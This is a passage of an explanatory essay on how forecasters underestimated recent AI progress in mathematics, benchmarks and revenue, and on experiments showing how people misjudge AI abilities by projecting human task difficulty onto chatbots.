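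Other forecasters did no better than the panel, and some did much worse. AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving an open problem of this caliber was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 14 people answered *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), and their median was December 2033. Their question was stricter, since it required the AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof.

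Even after the Navier–Stokes result, the next one surprised people. Superforecasters had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026 at 10%, Understanding AI reports, and Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

Skeptical forecasts over short periods held up. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus users whether this would happen before July 2025. The 73 who answered gave it a 1% chance, and no AI system solved one in that time.

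#### What the 10% was a forecast of

The panel's question resolves as "yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution. If AI helped with the solution, three of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that AI's part was original and important, and probably could not have been done without AI.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helped to write the panel's paper, checked the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that a problem counts as solved only when at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the solution. This took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. To count by the end of 2027, a proof would have had to appear by the end of 2025. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80%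 for 2040.

By the same rule, the institute cannot recognize OpenAI's September 2026 proof before September 2028. The 2027 question will therefore probably resolve "no", unless the institute announces earlier that it considers a solution correct, which the panel's wording seems to allow. Mayland's 2% would then get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. If the question had been whether AI would solve such a problem by 2027, the same 2% would score 0.96. The experts' 10% therefore partly reflects the institute's procedures, not just their opinion of what AI could do.

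It is hard to say how large that part was. The question's background material did not mention the two-year rule, so two people could both write 10%, one because of the rule and the other because she thought AI could not do it. The rule does not explain the 2054 median, since two extra years make little difference to a date 30 years away.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis could cause another dispute. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared with other mathematicians a 900-page draft proof written without AI. If his proof is correct, the five specialists would have to decide what "could not have been produced without the AI" means when a person has produced a proof without AI.

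#### Which reasons for doubt failed

In their written reasons, many doubtful panelists pointed to the record of one solution in 25 years. If that rate is constant, the chance of at least one solution in t years is 1 − e^(−t/25). From September 2025, this gives about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The first two numbers are close to the experts' medians of 10% and 20%, even though the calculation uses no information about AI. The public and the experts may have agreed because both did something like this calculation in their heads. But the rate describes what mathematicians achieved without these tools, so forecasters could not learn from it what would happen once the tools changed.

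Doubters also argued that success at the Olympiad was poor evidence. One mathematician observed that Olympiad problems take an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. That is true, but AI went from solving the first kind to solving the second in 14 months. Mayland had worried about the underlying mistake of assuming that what is extremely hard for people must be extremely hard for an AI.

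Others held that language models could never do it and that researchers would need entirely new designs. This argument from a missing mechanism failed, since Claude is a language model. The optimists on the panel had expected better versions of existing models to be enough, with help from human mathematicians and tools such as Lean, which is roughly how Alpöge and Claude worked. The optimists had named this combination in advance, which weakens the objection that it is a new design of sorts because Lean's checker is a conventional program.

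A subtler argument was that these problems require new concepts and that current AI cannot produce them. Tao made a version of the first claim in March 2026, when he said mathematicians were fairly sure that the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. AI has since proved the hypothesis, so at least one of the two claims is false, but nobody yet knows which. In October, OpenAI had proved a weaker result called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that that proof combined ideas people had already toyed with. He thinks the full proof uses "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much of the full proof is new theory.

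The panelists also had to weigh conflicting statements from two authorities. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. In June the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of them. Hassabis was much closer, though he named the wrong company and his date was a few months too early. By Goldman's criteria the president looks like the better witness, since he knows the problems and has no AI to sell, but Hassabis had seen work in progress that outsiders had not, and that outweighed his interest in boasting about it. Mayland called Hassabis's statement the biggest factor in his own forecast, which was double the panel's median for 2030.

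Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. He now thinks he overestimated the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

### Continuing the trend

In the previous cases, forecasters mostly reasoned about what a task requires. Extrapolating a measured trend avoids the need for that reasoning, and it predicted energy costs more accurately than the experts did. The method also helps with AI, but people have to choose which trend to extrapolate and how.

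FrontierMath shows both difficulties. The best score was 19% in April 2025, 40% at the end of that year and 94% in September 2026. A forecaster who expected another 21-point gain over the next eight and a half months would have predicted about 61%. Because the score cannot exceed 100%, a better method is to extrapolate the odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems missed. These rose from 19/81 = 0.23 to 40/60 = 0.67, a factor of 2.8. Another factor of 2.8 gives odds of about 1.9, or a score of 65%. Both forecasts are far below 94% but above the 32% that Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted for the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most panelists' forecasts.

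Todd gives two explanations for his low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether it would stay fast or fall back to the older trend, so he often chose a number in between. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, though it is as big as a rise from 10% to 20% on the scale where progress is steady.

Forecasters who expected fast progress in the first place did better, at least for a year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines that outdo workers at every task by 2030. Many were early in their careers, and few governments would have consulted them. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were these:

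| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exact, and the others missed in both directions. On Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low, the written reasons suggest that some people neglected the trend and relied on a feeling that the test was hard. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could easily be chance. So the survey does not show that believing in imminent AI makes people good forecasters. Progress was rapid in 2025, and a group of AI enthusiasts will look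 accurate in such a year.

### Forecasts that came too early

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the 18 months before October 2026. He ranks superforecasters and the public as furthest off and experts as somewhat closer. He judges that company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly, and says a reader who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Todd is not a neutral judge, because fast progress makes his own earlier article look better, but he also publishes his misses. Many of his examples are benchmarks and revenues that rose together, so they are not independent tests of anyone's judgment.

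The most detailed set of aggressive predictions is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over writing software and then becomes far more capable than people during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimate that measurable progress in the first year ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A July 2026 update raised this to about 75%. At 65%, a development the scenario expected within a year would take about 18 months.

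The accuracy of the individual predictions behind that average varied widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The result for task length depends on which predicted line is used, because the originally published graph contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 of the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 of the pace the model actually implied. The overall average gives each category equal weight, and giving each prediction equal weight instead raises it to 75%. The forecasters were grading their own work, but they chose the less flattering number as their headline figure.

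The record of individual famous claims looks worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of them and had graded five by September 2026. The prediction of an Olympiad gold medal was correct. The four misses were Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, OpenAI head Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and one about radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The site names no author and picks the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find, which are the most likely to be exaggerated, so its results are weak evidence about forecasts in general. Some verdicts also depend on a prediction's exact wording. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged it fairly accurate to say that coding AIs would function more like employees in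 2025, which is similar to Altman's claim.

Brooks has made his doubts easier to check than most skeptics have. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and space travel, and he grades them every New Year's Day. Many take the form "no earlier than". For example, he expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. Building such a robot sooner would refute this prediction, but nothing can confirm it until 2048. Each year without one supports it only slightly and, until 2035, supports a forecast of 2035 just as much. His list also leans toward machines that move about in the world, so a good record on it would not show that he is right about AI in mathematics.

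### Ability and use

Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021. His advice combined a forecast about what AI could do with one about what hospitals would do, and the second does not follow from the first. Even if a program finds tumors well, a hospital may still need someone to examine unusual cases, talk to the surgeon and take responsibility for mistakes.

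Most of the underestimates in the tournament and the panel were about AI's abilities, while forecasts of its use have been both too low and too high. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many had multiplied the last known figure by two or three. Epoch AI points out that the survey gave them an outdated starting point, but even tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would have given only about $19 billion, because revenue grew almost fivefold. The same forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

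Superforecasters on the panel also underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the two passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most of them, Todd included, thought AI would have no large effect on employment or total output by now, and he finds that it hasn't.

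The podcaster Patel has said that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but useful only as fast as the skeptics predict. The employment figures fit this claim, but the revenue figures do not. One reason for the mixed evidence is that different uses of AI face different obstacles. A company can subscribe to a chatbot in an afternoon, while a city may take years to approve driverless taxis.

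Mayland's forecast for those taxis shows one way to allow for the delay. The panel's organizers estimated that driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024, roughly 36,000 out of 13.6 million a day. Mayland looked at the growth of Waymo, then the only company offering such rides, and judged that the share was doubling every year. He therefore forecast 0.27 × 8 ≈ 2.2% for 2027, after three doublings, and 0.27 × 64 ≈ 17.3% for 2030, after six. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because each new city has its own regulations and the companies have to build the cars. The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027, more than three times his figure. Mayland suspects that the experts saw how fast AI was improving and assumed that the taxis would spread as fast.

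## Experiments on how people infer what an AI can do

A layperson usually judges an AI by giving it a few tasks and generalizing from the results. Brooks's 2017 essay lists this among the causes of bad forecasts, because people generalize about a machine as they would about a person. If a stranger describes a photo as people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume the stranger also knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one and whether people eat them. Brooks called the description a performance and the wider knowledge a competence. The image-labeling programs of 2017 could produce such a description but could not answer his questions about Frisbees. Today's chatbots answer them easily, but Brooks's claim was about how people generalize, and researchers have since tested it.

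### A model of human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, study human projection, the assumption that the same tasks are easy or hard for an AI as for people. Their model starts from how people reasonably judge each other. A person's chance of success p(θ, δ) rises with their ability θ and falls with the task's difficulty δ. Success is therefore better evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is better evidence of low ability when the task is easy. Designers of standardized tests use models of this type to score students.

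Projection enters when people apply the model to an AI. They know how hard a task t is for people, δ_H(t), but not how hard it is for the AI, δ_A(t). The difficulty they perceive is a mixture,

λ δ_H(t) + (1 − λ) δ_A(t),

where λ, the degree of projection, lies between 0 and 1. Someone with λ = 1 goes entirely by what is hard for people.

Suppose an office manager is trying out an AI. She thinks there is an 80% chance that it is strong and a 20% chance that it is weak, and she assumes success rates that would be reasonable for people:

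| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 98% | 90% |
| Weak | 70% | 30% |

Her estimate for a hard task is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 78%. The AI then fails an easy task. By Bayes's rule, the chance that it is strong falls to

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 0.016 / 0.076 ≈ 21%,

and her estimate for a hard task falls to 0.21 × 0.90 + 0.79 × 0.30 ≈ 43%. If the AI had failed a hard task instead, her estimate would have fallen only to 52%.

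This would be sound reasoning about a job applicant. But suppose the AI gets 78% of tasks right regardless of how hard people find them. Then her original estimate was exactly right, and she has wrongly lowered it by 35 points because of a failure that such an AI makes on more than one in five easy tasks. She may now avoid giving the AI hard tasks, even though it does them well.

### Predicting ChatGPT's math answers

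To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people didn't predict their difficulty for an AI. They took 414 multiple-choice math questions from an international test for students from fourth grade to high school, gave them to adults online, and defined each question's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. They also asked the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 each question once. ChatGPT got 82% right, against 67% for the average person. It missed about one question in five at every level of difficulty, which none of the human test-takers did.

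Another 911 people then predicted whether ChatGPT had answered questions correctly, and 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants answered each of ten questions themselves before giving the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had got it right. They earned more for accurate predictions. The instructions for the ChatGPT group never mentioned human test-takers, so participants were not prompted to compare ChatGPT with people.

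| | Easiest questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted for a random person | 85% | 30% |
| Predicted for ChatGPT | 90% | 65% |
| ChatGPT's actual results | about 80% | about 80% |

People expected too much of ChatGPT on easy questions and too little on hard ones. For every 10-point increase in a question's difficulty for humans, their predictions for ChatGPT fell by about 3 points, roughly half as much as predictions for a person. People seem to have treated ChatGPT much like a very good student, rather than only partly projecting human difficulty onto it. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, predictions for a person fell at almost the same rate as the ChatGPT group's predictions.

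Nobody had told participants that ChatGPT's results did not follow human difficulty, so their first guesses were reasonable. The next step tested more directly how they generalized. Each participant saw whether ChatGPT had solved one more question, either very easy or very hard for people, and then revised a prediction about a different, hard question. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that a success on a very hard question raised the prediction about 13 points more than a success on a very easy one. A failure on a very easy question lowered it about 5 points more than a failure on a very hard one, roughly half the gap in the office manager's case. The question's difficulty therefore affected predictions more after a success than after a failure.

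### Using the AI for everything or nothing

Projection can also distort decisions about which jobs to give an AI. Someone who projects fully and sees the AI beat people at one type of task concludes that it has more ability than people and so must beat them at other types too. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, such a person never settles on using the AI for only some tasks, even when that would be best. As the AI improves, the person adopts it too late and then uses it too widely.

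They tested this with two sets of math problems. People solved 78% of the "blue" problems and 23% of the "green" ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or to the AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. They then decided who would solve a final ten problems of each color. The best plan was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI, for an expected 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Mistakenly giving every problem to the AI would lower the expected score only slightly, to 13.2.

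For some participants, the AI was called "Morgan", had a human-like logo, and gave answers that appeared on the screen as if someone were typing. For others, the same AI was called a "black box", and the instructions avoided any hint of a person. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything and 55% chose the best plan. In the black-box group, 15% gave it everything and 73% chose the best plan.

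More than half of each group therefore split the work between people and the AI, which someone who projected fully would not do. Perhaps most people project only partly, or perhaps 60 rounds of feedback were enough to correct them. The improvement in choosing the best plan is also less certain than the drop in over-use. It appeared in a sample of 117 people who had read that the blue problems were at grade-school level and the green ones at high-school level. In an earlier sample of 309 people who had not read this, the black box reduced over-use but did not lead more people to the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux think many in that sample had misjudged which problems people find hard. The black box also made people less confident in the AI overall, though its effect on over-use remained after the researchers adjusted for initial confidence.

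### Mistakes no person would make

The field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Telling the parent whether to install the seat in the front or back of the car would be as useless as recommending baby food, but much less strange, because a person might make that mistake.

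Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the chatbot Dewey the same question in different words. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless but one as more reasonable. The researchers showed the reasonable mistakes to about 450 current or expecting parents and the strange ones to a similar number. The strange mistakes lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than the reasonable ones did. When offered a link to either Dewey or parenting articles, 39% of those who saw strange mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones.

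Both groups judged the same chatbot, so they could not both be right. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, which suggests that the group that saw strange mistakes judged it less accurately. The evidence that this affected people's later behavior is weak, because only about 6 people in that group (1.3%) went on to use Dewey, compared with about 15 (3.3%) in the other.

### The human generalization function

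In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied 79 tasks from two benchmarks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. They define the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), as a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, given how it answered another question x′. In their survey, people estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate.

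For most pairs of questions, seeing an answer to one did not change how people expected the other to be answered. An answer about a TV sitcom, for example, tells people little about skill at arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs likely to change people's minds and used those more often, so their 18,972 judgments contain more changes of mind than random pairs would have produced.

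They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether a person's belief would change, using the text of both questions and whether the first answer was right. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. So people generalize in a fairly regular way that depends partly on the subject matter.

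A model's mistakes influenced people's beliefs about it more than its successes did. BERT predicted an average 46% chance that people would change their beliefs after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. For example, a correct answer to a basic question about color does little to change people's expectations for a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to change them. Human projection predicts this pattern, although Vafa and colleagues warn that such interpretations do not hold for every pair of questions.

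Some of these generalizations failed badly. One model correctly tracked three people's position changes in a soccer match, then got a nearly identical puzzle wrong. It also got an economic calculation right but failed at basic arithmetic. People who saw the correct answers had raised their expectations for the questions it then missed.

A more capable model can make more mistakes in practice, because people may overestimate what else it can do. Imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve multivariable problems will probably trust it with all of calculus, including the single-variable problems it gets wrong, while a user of the first model may soon learn to ask it only for arithmetic.

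Vafa and colleagues compared eight language models by how well people's beliefs about each model matched its answers. If a person believes with probability b that a model will be right, the model earns b for a right answer and α(1 − b) for a wrong one, where α sets how much wrong answers count. With α = 1, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca scored lowest, at 0.466. With α = 99, which suits a user who will rely on a model only when at least 99% sure it is right, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca highest, at 0.392. They conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

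That result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers divide each score by the total weight of the model's answers. If a model gets 80% of questions right, its wrong answers carry 99 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 96% of the weight when α = 99. The score is then mostly people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong, and it improves almost not at all when the model gets fewer wrong. The difference between GPT-4 and Alpaca means that people were about one percentage point more confident on the questions GPT-4 missed than on those Alpaca missed. The beliefs also came from BERT's predictions for 500 sampled pairs, not from people who had used GPT-4. The results do suggest that people could not anticipate the larger models' mistakes any better than the smaller ones'.

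### One impression for many tasks

People in Vafa and colleagues' survey mostly saw no connection between unrelated questions, but people behave differently when they work with one AI for a while. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American adults checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures with help from a simulated AI. It was a script that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Each person did ten rounds of each task, in random order, and saw the correct answer after every round.

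People carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher that someone rated its accuracy at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions believing the AI was 80% accurate would therefore start the grammar task with an estimate about 12 points higher than someone who believed it was 40% accurate. The AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's expectations for the next, in an analysis that left out their stated beliefs. A tendency among optimists to give high ratings on every task would not explain that result by itself.

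Biswas and colleagues hold that a rational person would start afresh with each unrelated task. This seems too strict, since the same AI did all three tasks, and someone who has just watched it fail at grammar has some reason to doubt it at other tasks. Here, carrying beliefs from one task to the next misled people because the researchers had set the AI's accuracy separately for each task. Feedback corrected them only slowly, because within each task they changed their beliefs about half as much as Bayes's rule would require.

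People also generalize from one AI system to others. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. In another experiment, by Manoli and colleagues, seeing one AI behave harmfully made people more suspicious of AI systems in general. Seeing a human behave harmfully had a smaller effect on people's suspicion of humans.

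Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, cite a 2023 experiment by Markelle Kelly and others in which participants tended to see AI agents as "a single, unified intelligence" even when the evidence suggested otherwise. For their own study, Seymour and colleagues interviewed 20 students, so their results can show that certain beliefs exist but not how common they are. The students were new to Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, and approached it with habits from ChatGPT and web search. None said anything to suggest they viewed Microsoft differently from OpenAI.

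Some of the students also judged Copilot by signs that are more reliable in human writing, such as links to sources, which a person has usually looked at before citing. Most of the students took the mere presence of links as a reason to believe an answer. One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, and a link in the reply led to a training program, named after sage and thyme, on how to talk with people in distress. The student was confused but still thought the answer was probably right because it sounded logical.

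### Why one try is a poor sample

Many of the students in Seymour and colleagues' study thought that Copilot would give the same answer if they asked it the same question again later, as long as its sources had not changed. But language models can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next, so one try is not enough to tell whether an AI can answer a question.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how often this happens on tasks that people find easy. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

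The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family of questions. A person who asks one of these models one question, once, will almost certainly see it succeed, and will have little reason to suspect that it is inconsistent on about one family in seven.

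A single failure would have been even more misleading. The same five models could solve every family when allowed four attempts, so anyone who saw one of them fail and concluded that it lacked the ability would have been wrong each time.

How much people can learn from a single answer depends on the model. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked each of 12 models the same 226 questions about satellite images three times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was fairly consistent. About 96% of its right answers were to questions it got right all three times, and 79% of its wrong answers were to questions it always missed. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 46% and 62%, so more than half of its right answers were to questions it also got wrong at least once. These figures measure consistency when the same question is repeated, and are weaker evidence of how a model will do on a different question.

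Kelly and colleagues connect their results to the "jagged frontier" of AI ability, which means that AI can do some very complex tasks but not some trivial ones. The term comes from a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. Dreyfuss and Raux report that in this experiment, highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether it could do a task.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy things in general, because a starting question was included only if at least one of five models answered it wrong in May or June 2026 and reviewers found such a failure absurd. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids part of this problem. It was designed to establish, independently of model performance, that people could easily answer its 2,876 questions about images. Models still showed consistent weaknesses on it.

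### Old models and new ones

Two of these studies used ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4, which are now far out of date. Their results, such as an error rate of one fifth on grade-school math questions, are poor guides to what AI can do in 2026. The findings about what people infer depend less on those models, because participants in Vafa and colleagues' survey did not know which model they were judging, and Biswas and colleagues used no model.

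However, projection causes errors only when AI ability is out of line with human difficulty, and this may change as models improve. The mismatch still exists, but much of it is now in vision. In Humanity's First Exam, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than on text. The mismatch may also be shrinking, since the leading models made significant progress on the exam in six months, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

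On some tasks, how hard people find a problem is a useful guide to how hard it is for an AI. *CREATE* (2026) tested people and 11 models on picture puzzles that ask for a concept the images share. Fewer models solved the puzzles that people rated as harder, but the correlation was −0.33, compared with −0.76 between the same ratings and people's own success. People solved 26 puzzles that every model missed, and models solved 9 that no participant did. Someone who used human difficulty to predict these models' success would have done better than chance but been too confident.

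The way people generalize may also change as they come to understand the models better, as Vafa and colleagues note. Dreyfuss and Raux ran their math experiments in 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were newer to most people. If people still generalize the same way, they may now make more serious errors after seeing a model's impressive successes than after seeing its simple mistakes. Mistakes on simple text questions have become rarer, while models have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century. A person who hears about such a proof and generalizes as Dreyfuss and Raux's participants did will expect the same model to be better at counting coffee mugs than it is.

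## Whether knowing how AI works improves judgement of it

People who misjudge an AI after seeing a few of its answers might judge it better if they knew more about it. That could mean knowing how it works, using it often, or knowing what recent tests have found. A person can have any one of these without the others. For example, a statistician may be able to explain the transformer without having opened a chatbot in months, and an office worker who uses one all day may think it looks up its answers in a database.

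### What people think a chatbot does

The office worker's view is the most common one. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI is doing when it answers a question. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on Punya Mishra's blog, 45% said it was looking up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it was following a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person was writing the answers. Only 28% said it was guessing which words should come next, barely more than the 25% expected if people had picked at random from the four options. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% the database. They knew more than non-users about how models learn, but only 39% of the whole sample knew that models learn from huge amounts of text. A third believed that programmers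 had written rules for how to write.

The post warns that people who imagine a database will trust the answers too much. That is plausible, but the warning goes beyond the poll questions it reports, which are about how chatbots work. The database view could also make people expect too little. No database held a disproof of Erdős's conjecture before a model produced one, so anyone who applied that view consistently would have ruled it out. Nor does the right answer protect people from mistakes. Carlini knew very well that language models predict text when he concluded, around 2021, that they would never write more than a few coherent paragraphs. (The right answer is also a simplification, since many chatbots now search the web before they reply.)

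Some polls test vocabulary more than understanding. About half of the Searchlight sample knew what it means for an AI to "hallucinate", and the post concludes that the other half do not know AI can make things up. But 21% thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and some of them may have seen false answers without knowing the term. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) instead had 960 Americans read descriptions of an invented chatbot, Waso, going wrong in everyday use. Most participants were aware of failures that appear in the answers, including hallucination, but they often did not know about problems that begin earlier, such as in how developers collect data.

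YouGov (2026) found in April that 34% of Americans, and 41% of those who use AI daily, knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model". People also differ in what they take "AI" to mean. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults which technology "AI" first brought to mind, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. Two people who agree that "AI" will never do something may therefore be thinking of different technologies.

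### Tasks that seem to need feelings

In May 2024 Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults which tasks an AI could do as well as a skilled person only if it had subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from a point of view of its own. These are the shares who thought a task required it:

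| Task | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 43% | 68% |
| Act as a fair judge | 33% | 61% |
| Write a complex book | 34% | 56% |
| Work as a teacher | 23% | 38% |
| Develop a scientific theory | 25% | 31% |
| Write a bestseller | 16% | 26% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 10% | 20% |

Most of the public thought that an AI without feelings could write a bestseller but not a complex book. The two groups' views differed least on scientific theories and most on judges.

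Believing that a task requires subjective experience limits how likely one can think AI is to do it, because AI may lack that experience. The median member of the public put the chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2034 at 30%. Someone who gives that figure and thinks a therapist must have feelings cannot consistently put the chance of an AI matching a skilled therapist by 2034 above 30%. The researchers' median was similar, at 25%, but fewer of them thought the tasks required subjective experience, so they had less reason to expect AI to fail.

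Nobody can yet check whether these answers are right. Even if an AI became an excellent therapist, a person who had thought the job required feelings could conclude that the AI had them. Training in machine learning also may not help anyone decide whether a fair judge needs feelings. Only about 6% of the invited researchers took part, so the participants may not be typical.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

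People who choose the wrong answer in a poll may still feel that they understand chatbots. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overrate their understanding of much simpler things. They asked Yale graduate students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then explained in writing, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after they tried to answer a question that required understanding the device. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and did not appear for procedures, such as baking cookies.

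They suspected that people mistake seeing a device's parts for knowing how the parts work together, since the illusion was strongest for devices whose parts are mostly visible. If so, people might overestimate their understanding of a chatbot less than their understanding of a zipper, because they cannot see any of the chatbot's parts.

Explanations of an AI may bring back the illusion of understanding it. In 2021 Michael Chromik and colleagues gave people without technical training explanations of a model's individual decisions, showing how much each piece of information had raised or lowered the result. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 online. They felt that they understood the model as a whole, but less so after the researchers questioned them about it.

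Both experiments measured how well people thought they understood something, not how well they could judge its limits. Someone who can't explain how a zipper works still knows that it will jam if cloth gets caught. The illusion of understanding is more harmful when people infer a technology's limits from their explanation of how it works. For example, someone who says that a chatbot can't do original mathematics because it only predicts words could try Rozenblit and Keil's exercise and write down each step from the premise to the conclusion.

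### Knowledge and willingness to use AI

Across seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite. Tully and colleagues asked 301 people online, and 64% predicted that those who knew more would be more receptive to AI. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more.

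In one of the studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and read a report written by ChatGPT. They then rated how much they would use such a tool for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Each additional correct answer on the test was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, or about half a point for ten more correct answers.

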